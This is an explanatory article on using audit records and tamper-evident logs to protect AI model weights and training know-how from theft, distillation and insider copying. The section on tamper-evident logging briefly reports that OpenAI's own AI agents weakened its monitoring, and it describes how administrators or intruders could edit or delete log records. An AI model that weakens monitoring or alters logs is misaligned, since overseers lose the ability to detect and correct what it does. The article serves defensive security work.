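# Audit records as protection for AI model weights and intellectual property

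## What is an audit record, and what is it meant to protect?

An audit record is an entry that a computer system writes when something happens on it, recording who did what to which object, when, from where and with what result. A system's audit records, kept in order, make up its audit log. Banks and hospitals have long kept such logs to see who viewed a customer's account or a patient's file. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep them for much the same reason. Their property is expensive to make and easy to copy, and many employees and programs must use it every day. After a theft, the owner needs to find out what was taken, when, and through which account.

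### A model is a file

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called the model weights. During training, a cluster of computers processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they do not lose weeks of work in a crash. A developer therefore holds many copies of a model at different stages, and a late checkpoint can be worth nearly as much as the finished product.

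Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Most customers never hold the model's weights. Their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API) to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The developer can refuse, charge for, or record each request.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it, known as inference. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes (about four for every three words). At that price, $78 million pays for inference on more than 15 trillion tokens.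 Apart from the weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and RAND notes that the weights themselves may reveal the architecture. A thief can also run the model without the safeguards that its developer applies to the commercial version, a danger raised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

The weights file is large, which helps the defender somewhat. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes and called their removal "non-trivial but possible". RAND adds that most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file, so a developer can place the weights behind interfaces that let staff use them without copying them. Complete reads of the file then become rare, so a record of one is a useful sign of possible theft.

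### Three ways to lose it

Copying the weights is the most complete loss, because the thief gets a working model at once and can modify it or build on it.

A thief can also take the know-how behind a model. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, divides this know-how into algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware. Algorithmic secrets include the model's design, the sequence of training steps and ideas that researchers have not yet tried. Many can be written in a few sentences, so an intruder can copy them from a messaging system or a researcher can take them to a new employer. Training data range from trillions of words of scraped text to carefully written examples and human ratings. The most sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs, though these are of little use to a thief without access to a leading-edge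 chip factory.

A small amount of know-how can save a developer a lot of computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, cites a measurement on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a developer whose private methods are one year ahead of a rival's gets nearly three times as much from each chip.

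This kind of property is also the hardest to cover with audit records, which protect know-how only as far as it is stored in files, code and messages. Copying a code repository can leave a log entry, but a remark over dinner does not. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as casual conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

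The remaining way in is the public API, which a rival can use for distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but rivals can distill them too. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing so in September 2026. Toner stresses that distillation cannot reproduce a model wholesale, but it lets a rival speed up or skip parts of its own development. The rival never opens a file on the developer's servers and sends only the kinds of requests the API is meant to answer, so the developer has to look for traces in its records of inference.

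### Attackers and known thefts

Most later work builds on RAND's 2024 framework. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if several experts said it had been used, or if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely. It then described five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to know-how, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five levels. A developer may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

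On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the rating came from two people familiar with the assessments, and Reuters could not confirm it. ProtoThema writes that a company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remains open to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic replied that defence against such states needs more investment, and OpenAI said it uses multiple layers of protection.

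Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole model weights. It describes letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the weights illegally, and how the companies defend against such attempts. Senators had already asked AI companies in April 2026 how they vet and monitor staff with privileged access, in letters that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published.

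By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Thefts of know-how are better documented. Toner lists a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications; the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips; and the April 2026 theft of four terabytes of data from Mercor, a training-data supplier.

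In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs models for others, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Its first notice to customers reported no detected access to their models or datasets. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, recounts that intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider on 24 October. An updated notice in November reported that the intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) describes the models as "partially created" and places that access in the first breach. If that is right, the reassurance in the first notice was mistaken. It is also unclear whether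 "incomplete" means part of a finished file or the whole of an unfinished one, which would matter to the customer.

The small number of known thefts offers little reassurance, because a theft by copying can go unnoticed. Unlike a stolen laptop, a copied file is still in its place the next morning. The owner learns of the copy from a record of the copying, or from the thief's later conduct, or never.

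### One record, field by field

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of security measures, or controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current revision was published in 2020 and had a minor update in August 2025. Control AU-3 lists six things an audit record must establish. The official wording appears in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for use by US federal agencies. In the invented record below, someone copies a checkpoint from a storage server to a workstation.

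| What AU-3 requires | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| What type of event occurred | File read, complete copy |
| When it occurred | 14 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Where it occurred | From storage server ckpt-03 to workstation ws-212 |
| Source of the event | Copy program, process 88121, started by account research-0417 |
| Outcome | Success |
| Identity of the people, programs or objects involved | Account research-0417; file run7/step-480000 |

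NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, matches ordinary log fields to the six items. Time stamps record when an event happened, network addresses record where, and user or process identifiers record its source and who or what was involved. File names are relevant to four of the six items. Without them, a log can show that an account read something from the storage server, which it may do a thousand times a day, but not that it read the newest checkpoint.

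NIST requires the timestamps in audit records to use either Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or a stated offset from it. An event recorded at 02:14 UTC happened at 18:14 the previous evening in California, when many employees may still have been at work. A reader who mistook 02:14 for local time could find the event suspicious. Clocks that disagree can also make events appear in the wrong order. If the storage server's clock runs five minutes behind the login server's, the combined log can show a copy before the login that made it possible.

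The outcome field is useful when it records a failure. One refused read is usually a typing error, but forty in a row, each on a different checkpoint, look more like a search.

AU-3's basic list does not include the amount of data read or the contents of the file. An enhancement, AU-3(1), leaves each organisation to define additional fields, and a byte count and a hash are obvious choices for weights. A byte count shows whether a program read the first few lines of the file or all of it. A hash is a short value computed from the file's contents. Any change to the contents changes the hash, but renaming the file does not, so the hash identifies the checkpoint under any name.

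However many fields the developer adds, the record identifies the account research-0417, not the person using it. A thief with that account's password produces the same entry as its owner.

### What a record can do

Permissions, encryption and limits on network traffic can block a copy, while an audit record only documents what happened. The copy in the table succeeded, and the log recorded it correctly. A developer can link logging to blocking. For example, NIST offers an optional control that shuts a system down when its logging fails, although the shutdown rule stops the activity, not the record itself.

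What a developer can get from records is an alarm, some deterrence, a reconstruction of events, and proof.

Audit records work as an alarm only if a person or program reads them soon enough to act. NIST's control AU-6 requires regular review for "inappropriate or unusual activity" and leaves the frequency to the organisation. With weekly review, a theft can go unnoticed until six days after it ended. Several terabytes of weights take time to move, so an operator who gets an early warning can cut the connection, but a paragraph of training advice moves too quickly to be stopped this way.

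An audit log can deter people even if nobody reads it, as long as they know about it and expect consequences. An employee, who has a career to lose and can easily be found, has much more reason to care than a foreign intelligence officer working through a stolen account.

Reconstruction begins after an incident. Fireworks hired an outside firm, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, to work out what the intruders had reached. Such an investigation depends on what the company decided months earlier to log and how long it decided to keep the logs. NIST therefore asks organisations to justify their choice of events to log by explaining how it would support "after-the-fact investigations of incidents".

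An audit record used as proof must meet a higher standard, because a judge or opposing lawyer may doubt it. NIST covers proof in a separate control, AU-10, which requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. FedRAMP applies AU-3 to all three listed service classes but AU-10 only to Class D, the most demanding. A company can therefore fully satisfy AU-3 and still be unable to prove which person performed an action. In a trade-secret case, the log may also serve as evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the material secret.

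These uses require different things from the same log. An alarm can work from a few fields if they arrive within seconds. An investigator can wait for days but may need an entry that seemed unimportant when the system wrote it. A court will also want to know who could have changed that entry since.

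## Which events need recording, from training data to release?

A developer decides which events to log before anyone knows what a thief will take. If it logs access only to the finished weights, it will miss a thief who takes the training data, an earlier checkpoint or a partner's copy. The table below lists the events to record at each stage, from training data to the deletion of old copies. Each row adds fields to the six items that AU-3 requires.

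| Event | Fields to add | Theft they can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a dataset | Dataset version and hash, rows or bytes read, project | Bulk copying of training data |
| Starting a training job | Person behind the job, code version, dataset, starting checkpoint | Private training on company data or from a company model |
| Writing a checkpoint | Training run, step, hash, size, location | An extra copy outside the normal store |
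| Reading a checkpoint | Hash, bytes read, destination | Copying of the weights |
| Releasing a decryption key | Key, file it opens, requesting program, approval | Theft of encrypted weights |
| Fine-tuning | Parent model, new data, submitter, hash of the result | Export of a secret model under a new name |
| Evaluation | Checkpoint hash, test, machine used | Copying from a test machine |
| Serving a request | Customer account, model version, token counts, request and response or a summary | Distillation, or probing of the model's design |
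| Sending a copy to a partner or cloud | Recipient, approval, hash, bytes sent, destination | Unapproved transfers |
| Deleting a copy | Hash, location, person who ordered it, result | A copy that someone kept back |

Many of these events appear in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry body's checklist for auditors of companies that train models. Others come from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which describes what an organisation should record so that it can later establish which model was running, what data went into it and who approved it. The paper focuses on harmful outputs, not theft. For instance, it includes an event for saving a checkpoint but none for reading one, so a developer worried about theft has to add a read event.

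### Training data and training jobs

Researchers read training data every day, so a record that shows only that someone opened it reveals little. Someone looking for errors might open a few hundred examples, while a training job reads the whole dataset. Recording the number of rows or bytes read distinguishes the two. The dataset's version shows whether an account read scraped web pages, which a rival could collect for itself, or examples that the developer paid experts to write. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check that the log covers access to research data as well as finished training datasets, and that it includes failed attempts.

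Training jobs usually run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the record includes only that account, every job on the cluster appears to have the same user. The developer therefore also needs to record who submitted the job and which checkpoint, if any, it started from. These details can expose an employee who uses the company's cluster and data to build a private model.

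The settings of a training run are also know-how, so a log that holds them in full is worth stealing. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by logging only a hash of the settings file and keeping the file itself under tighter access rules.

### Checkpoints and decryption keys

Every saved checkpoint is another file to protect. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to compare a company's inventory of models with its training job logs. If a job produced a model that is missing from the inventory, someone may have hidden it, but more likely someone forgot about it and nobody is monitoring who reads it.

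A cluster has to load a complete checkpoint whenever it restarts after a crash, so a complete read is not suspicious in itself. The destination is more revealing. A copy sent to a workstation needs an explanation, because checkpoints normally move between storage servers and the cluster.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, apply similar reasoning to deployed models. They cover 14 categories of threat and match each kind of attack to the traces it should leave. For insider theft, they recommend monitoring the model registry, the store from which a company's systems fetch model versions. A download much larger than a routine lookup could be a copy of the weights, especially if outbound network traffic jumps soon afterwards. They would also flag an unreleased model that is unexpectedly promoted to production, because this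 can make its file easier to take. This is a position paper that does not test these signals, so it does not estimate how many thefts they would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. It also excludes attacks during training, when many of the checkpoints are created.

If the developer encrypts its stored weights, a copied file is useless without the decryption key. A separate key service releases the key to programs that need it and keeps its own log. The Cloud Security Alliance wants timestamped records of each key's creation, use, replacement and destruction, with a link to the model or dataset the key protects.

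An investigator can compare the key-release records with the file reads. A read with no key release may mean that someone has copied the encrypted file and hopes to get the key later. A key release with no read suggests that the requester already has a copy of the file. The comparison stops helping once a program has decrypted the weights into a machine's memory, because anyone who controls that machine can copy them without requesting the key again.

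### Fine-tuning, evaluation and serving

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The new model has a different hash, although most of its value comes from the original. An employee could fine-tune a secret model for a few minutes, give the result a harmless-sounding name and export it under weaker rules. A field in the audit record that names the parent model helps prevent this, provided the parent's restrictions also apply to its descendants. Zhang and colleagues would check the identity of whoever digitally signed each fine-tuning job and review any unsigned job, because an attacker might use fine-tuning to remove a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a model's output.

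Evaluations need recording because a test may run on machines outside the training cluster, and each of those machines may then hold another copy of the weights. The record should list the machines used as well as the score, since the score alone doesn't help anyone find those copies.

For a deployed model, the difficult choice is how much of each conversation to keep. The Cloud Security Alliance would record inputs and summaries of outputs "where feasible". Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. Hashing protects customers' privacy but hides similarity between prompts, because two prompts that differ by one word have unrelated hashes. Zhang and colleagues treat long runs of nearly identical prompts as a possible sign that someone is copying the model. A developer that keeps only hashes cannot look for such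 runs afterwards, so it has to measure how similar prompts are before it discards the text.

Response times can matter too. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who sends many slightly different requests and measures how long the server takes to start answering. Small differences in timing can reveal details of the model's architecture, even if the attacker has no interest in the answers.

### Copies sent out and copies deleted

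Once a developer sends its weights to a partner or a cloud provider, its own servers no longer log everything that happens to the weights. The transfer record should therefore identify the exact file, the recipient, the approval and the number of bytes sent. If the approved file is two terabytes and the recipient downloaded three, they probably received something else as well.

A deletion record shows that a storage system carried out a command, but other copies may remain. The record still helps a company count its copies. If a log shows that five copies of a checkpoint were created and three were deleted, two should remain. If a scan of the company's storage finds three copies, either a deletion failed or someone made a copy that isn't in the log.

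A thief who walks out with a storage drive may leave no transfer record, so the Cloud Security Alliance also calls for door records at places that hold checkpoints or AI chips. It wants auditors to verify that the company can match door records with records of access to its models.

### How to join the records

The storage server, job scheduler, key service and transfer system may each keep their own log. An investigator can combine these logs only if they record people, files and times consistently.

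One researcher may appear as research-0417 on the storage server, as an email address in the job scheduler and as a badge number at the door. The developer needs a directory that links all three to one permanent identity, and should never reassign an old account name to a new employee. Programs need identities too. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) suggests a separate one for each training pipeline, inference service and model-monitoring program, with each service account restricted to particular datasets, model files and computers. When an AI agent works for an employee, the record should name both so that an investigator can tell which of them opened a file.

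The clocks that timestamp audit records need a common time source. The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to define how far a clock may drift, monitor the drift, and assess whether a discrepancy would affect their ability to reconstruct an incident.

The hash is the shared name for datasets and checkpoints. A large model's checkpoint may consist of hundreds of files, in which case the developer can hash each file and then hash the list of results. An encrypted copy has a different hash from the original, so the developer needs to record both hashes.

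Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format in which every event has fields for the time, system, actor and event type, along with identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The invented example below adapts their approach to follow a dataset into a checkpoint and then to a partner, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | System | Account | Event | Linking details |
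|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, 09:12 | Data store | data-0088 | Dataset registration | Dataset d41a |
| 3 September, 16:40 | Job scheduler | train-run7, for research-0230 | Start of training | Dataset d41a; run7 |
| 9 November, 05:31 | Checkpoint store | train-run7 | Checkpoint save | run7, step 480000; weights 7c1e |
| 16 November, 14:02 | Approval system | release-0012 | Approval for partner P-31 | Weights 7c1e; approval A-209 |
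| 16 November, 15:20 | Key service | export-service | Key release | Weights 7c1e; approval A-209 |
| 16 November, 15:26 to 19:58 | Transfer system | partner-P-31 | Complete download, 2.1 terabytes | Weights 7c1e; approval A-209 |

If a file with the hash 7c1e turns up on a stranger's server, a search for that hash returns the last four records. The checkpoint record contains the run number, which identifies the training job, and the job record contains the hash of the dataset. The developer then knows what the thief has, what data went into it and which partner received a copy.

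The approval number also helps establish the order of events when a clock is wrong. If the transfer system's clock were ten minutes slow, the download would appear to begin at 15:16, before the key release. But the approval must have come before both, since both records contain its number.

The same search would also find the copy of this checkpoint described earlier, which research-0417 sent to a workstation at 02:14 on 14 November, two days before the approval. That copy has no approval number. It is a second possible source of the leak, and the joined log doesn't show which of the two copies was the source. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

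The developer's chain ends with the download, and the partner may refuse to share its own logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the partner publish a digitally signed pointer to each relevant entry, with a few harmless details such as the file's hash. The developer could then check that the partner's records refer to the right checkpoint without reading the rest. This method depends on the partner keeping honest records.

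### How far published guidance goes

The Cloud Security Alliance provides the fullest list of events, but its list of fields is less complete. It requires records to include the event type, time, actor, source, a link to the model version, and identifiers that connect related actions. It does not mention a byte count or destination. An auditor could demand both under a broader requirement for enough context to support an investigation, but a less strict auditor could pass a log that does not show whether someone briefly viewed a file or copied all of it.

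RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems at each phase of development and use, concentrates on prevention. For deployed models, it recommends encryption, access controls, version monitoring and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices. The full table for this phase, RAND's *Deploy*, lists 19 controls for weights, including hash checks, badge systems and a central inventory. None of the 19 is for event logging, and the inventory covers only models in production. A developer that followed only this table would make its weights harder to steal but might struggle to investigate a theft.

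NIST is adapting its general catalogue to AI through overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system. The January outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. NIST says monitoring tools should track interactions with all training datasets. It lists AU-2, on choosing which events to log, and AU-6, on reviewing the log, as candidates for the overlay, but has not yet written AI-specific text for either.

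The outline applies its control against exfiltration to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the assumption that ordinary IT methods may be enough while a model is in development. That may suit a company with a small maintenance model, but it is much less suitable for the developer of a large language model, because checkpoints from late in training are valuable.

AI developers still lack a NIST overlay written for them. NIST has planned a separate volume for them and aimed to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists the January outline as the latest overlay text. The page changed in October 2026 mainly because an executive order directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

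### What developers record in practice

Machine-learning teams already keep detailed logs, but mostly to improve their models. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined what 85 GitHub projects logged, along with 5,733 calls to software libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation and security. Some projects encrypted sensitive data but logged nothing about the encryption.

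The researchers also surveyed practitioners and received 22 responses, a participation rate of 0.8%. Twenty respondents said they considered, documented or logged measures such as accuracy, and 19 said the same of training settings and error values. Only one said so of measures of encryption performance, yet 18 of the 22 agreed an audit needs a log of the methods used to protect sensitive data.

This is weak evidence about theft because the sample is tiny, the respondents may be unusually interested in logging, and Foalem and colleagues were studying responsible AI rather than stolen models. The survey's encryption measure concerned speed, so even the one respondent who chose it may not have recorded who used a key. But the results do suggest that a team can log its training thoroughly and still know little about access to its files.

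Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and described a similar gap, calling machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts. They advised organisations to carry out the attacks that would harm them most and check that they could trace the resulting log entries back to each attack. A developer could do this by copying a dummy checkpoint along every route it can think of, then asking its security team to find the copies.

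A good place to start recording would be notebooks, interactive documents such as Jupyter or Colab in which researchers load data and run code a piece at a time. When a notebook loads a dataset, the storage server logs one ordinary read. If the researcher then saves the data to another file or sends it elsewhere, the storage log doesn't record that. The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to set security requirements for notebooks, but the developer still has to collect logs from the notebook server and the network to see what happened after the read.

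Personal devices create a similar problem. The company's server can log a download to a laptop, but not a later copy from the laptop to a USB drive. Only monitoring software on the laptop could record that copy, and an employee's own machine may not have any.

Even a complete log can't identify which person used a shared service account. If ten engineers know the password, the log can narrow a theft to those ten at best, and not even that far if the password has leaked. Separate accounts solve most of this problem with little effort, although engineers may resist them when they need to fix a broken job at night.

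Contractors often hold data on their own systems. The thief in the Mercor case, for example, did not need to access the servers of the AI companies that Mercor supplied with training data. Even a complete log of a customer's own systems might contain no trace of such a theft. The customer would need the supplier's records and a contractual right to see them.

When a developer rents a data centre, the records are divided in much the same way. The cloud operator can log access to the hardware and the underlying storage, while the developer logs what its own programs do. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators' obligations, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A developer that rents its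 computers should therefore settle in advance which of the operator's logs it will receive, how quickly, and whether they use the same identities and hashes as its own.

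## How can a log be built so that altering it leaves a trace?

The person who runs a log may have the most reason to edit it. An administrator who copies a checkpoint can often delete the line that recorded the copy and leave a log that looks complete. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account can do the same. An AI agent might also edit a log. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own AI agents had weakened its monitoring.

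Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, expected attackers to target the audit logs of machine-learning systems, but regarded protecting those logs as an ordinary data-integrity problem. The main methods predate today's AI companies. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider insiders with enough access to subvert the logging system itself. They accept that it may be impossible to stop such insiders from tampering, so they aim to make the log tamper-evident, which means guaranteeing that an auditor can detect the tampering.

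### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log stores a hash next to each record. The hash covers the record and the previous hash:

Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ)

Here Xₙ is record number n, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from an empty value. If an administrator changes the account name in record 2, C₂ changes. C₃ depends on C₂, so it changes too, as does every later value. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first stored value that doesn't match.

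The administrator can also recalculate the chain, because the hash function is public and uses no secret. A short program can replace every value after the edit. The chain therefore helps only if someone else holds a recent value. If the log server sends its newest value to an outside auditor every midnight, the administrator can't change yesterday's records without causing a mismatch, but can still change today's.

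*AuditWeave* (2026) applies a hash chain to AI-assisted work in fields such as finance and healthcare. It records document searches, data transformations and model outputs in one ledger, so that a reviewer can trace the evidence behind a conclusion. A developer could use the same approach to link a dataset to a training job, but would still have to keep recent chain values where its own administrators cannot alter them.

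### Keys that the machine destroys

A machine may be offline for hours, or an intruder may take it over between two midnight messages. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that contacts a trusted checking machine only occasionally. The two machines begin with a shared secret key, A₀. For each record, the logging machine calculates a tag and then the next key:

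Tₙ = MAC(Aₙ, Cₙ)

Aₙ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aₙ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is like a hash but requires a secret key. The machine uses the key Aₙ to compute a MAC of the chain value Cₙ, then calculates the next key, Aₙ₊₁, and permanently erases Aₙ.

An intruder who takes over the machine just after record 1,000 finds A₁₀₀₁ but no earlier key. To alter record 900 undetected, the intruder would need A₉₀₀ to calculate a new tag, and getting A₉₀₀ would require running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible. Cryptographers call this forward security. The checking machine kept A₀, so it can calculate every key and test every tag.

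The intruder can delete records but can't hide the gap. If the intruder deletes the last 100 of 1,000 records, the first 900 still have valid tags, but without A₉₀₁ the intruder can't write a valid record 901, not even one that closes the log. The checking machine therefore receives a log that breaks off.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from Aₙ, which the machine destroys after use. An intruder therefore can't read the old records, which helps if they list checkpoint locations or training settings. The checking machine can release decryption keys for only some types of record, so an investigator could read the file-access records without seeing customers' conversations.

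The weak point of this design is the checking machine, because anyone who holds A₀ can calculate all the later keys and forge the entire log. A developer therefore gains little if one administrator runs both machines. In an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a more practical version that uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but having that key doesn't help them forge one.

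Attackers can also exploit the delay between writing a record and protecting it. Many systems hold new records in a queue first, and an intruder who is quick enough can edit that queue, which may include the record of the action that gave them control. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Nitro, which calculates each record's contribution to a running tag immediately, inside the operating system's kernel. Nitro also encrypts its stored tags. In an earlier system that left them unencrypted, an intruder could delete recent records and pass off an old tag as the current one.

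In tests by Zhao and colleagues, competing loggers lost between 31% and 98% of records under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. Such losses can help a thief as much as tampering. A storage server that drops most of its records when busy may drop the one showing that a checkpoint was read, and the remaining records will still pass every check.

### A tree that makes checking cheap

A hash chain is slow to check. Crosby and Wallach calculate that proving one randomly chosen record belongs to a chain of 80 million would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. They replace the chain with a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it and one root hash covers all the records. They also assume that the log server might be dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey protect only records written before an intrusion.

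Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define its two kinds of hash as follows:

Hash of a record = H(0 ‖ record)

Hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

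The table below shows a tree with four records, laid out like the one in Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. The records continue the invented story of the copied checkpoint, and the short hash values are also invented. The last column shows the tree after an administrator has changed the account in record 2 from research-0417 to research-0230.

| Hash | What it covers | Original value | Value after the edit |
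|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Record 1: research-0417 logs in | 3fa0 | 3fa0 |
| h2 | Record 2: research-0417 copies a checkpoint | b81c | **05d9** |
| h3 | Record 3: train-run7 saves a checkpoint | 6e42 | 6e42 |
| h4 | Record 4: research-0417 logs out | c97f | c97f |
| h12 | h1 and h2 | 19e6 | **e20b** |
| h34 | h3 and h4 | 84ad | 84ad |
| Root | h12 and h34 | 5d30 | **a7f4** |

An outside auditor received the original root, 5d30, before the edit and now asks for record 2. The log server returns the edited record with an inclusion proof, which consists of h1 and h34, the only other hashes the auditor needs to calculate the root. The auditor hashes the record to get 05d9, combines that with h1 (3fa0) to get e20b, and combines the result with h34 (84ad) to get a7f4. This doesn't match 5d30, so the check fails. The administrator can't fix this by sending false values for h1 and h34, because finding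 values that lead to 5d30 would mean breaking the hash function.

If the administrator publishes a7f4 as the root and the auditor asks for record 3, the server sends h4 and the new h12, the calculation gives a7f4, and the check passes. Record 3 is genuine and belongs to the tree with that root. An auditor who had not kept the old root would see nothing wrong.

The auditor therefore also needs a consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree contains all the older records unchanged. Suppose the log has grown to six records. If the older records are unchanged, the new root is the hash of the old root (5d30) and h56, which covers records 5 and 6. The server has to send only h56. The auditor hashes it with 5d30 and compares the result with the new root. The administrator built the new root from a7f4 instead of 5d30, so the two don't match.

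Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion, so an inclusion proof for a log of a billion records needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. An inclusion proof in a hash chain of the same length would need half a billion hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes. A consistency proof for the tree needs at most 31 hashes.

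Crosby and Wallach measured a proof of about 3,100 bytes in their log of 80 million records. This is larger than the minimum partly because it also contains a path to the newest record. On a computer from 2009, their software added 1,750 records a second using one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware signed the roots. At the higher rate, adding a billion records would take just over a day.

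Crosby and Wallach also describe how to search the log without trusting the server. Each hash in the tree can carry a summary of the records below it, such as the largest payment in a bank's log. An AI developer could store the size of the largest read. An auditor could then ask for every read above one terabyte and check that the list is complete, because any branch with a smaller maximum can't contain one. Similarly, the server can delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

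*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that groups records of model training into a Merkle tree and puts only the root on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The root stays the same size however long the training lasts, and the full entries, which take up more space with every event, are stored elsewhere. Someone who holds one entry and its proof can check it without seeing the rest. A developer could use this to show a partner the record of one transfer and keep the others private.

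### Why a log needs outside witnesses

Whoever controls a log server could maintain two trees, one with the record of the theft for the security team and one without it for the outside auditor. If each tree only grows, every inclusion proof and consistency proof will pass. In their specification, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave the solution to others. They say that until there is one, users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

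Readers can detect the deception by comparing roots with one another. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers exchange roots regularly, or that the server publish each root publicly, such as in a newspaper. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines record one another's chain values. A developer's storage server, key service and job scheduler could do this every few minutes. An intruder would then have to alter several logs to hide one edit, but this wouldn't stop an administrator who controls all three systems.

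A more organised solution uses witnesses, which are servers run by independent organisations. Each witness stores the last root it signed for each log. When a log grows, the log server sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the new tree extends the old one. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* defines a common format for these signatures. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

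Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives an example with three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, Mullvad and Valsorda's company, Geomys. A tree's root needs signatures from two of them to be accepted. To get two conflicting trees accepted, the server would need at least one witness to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

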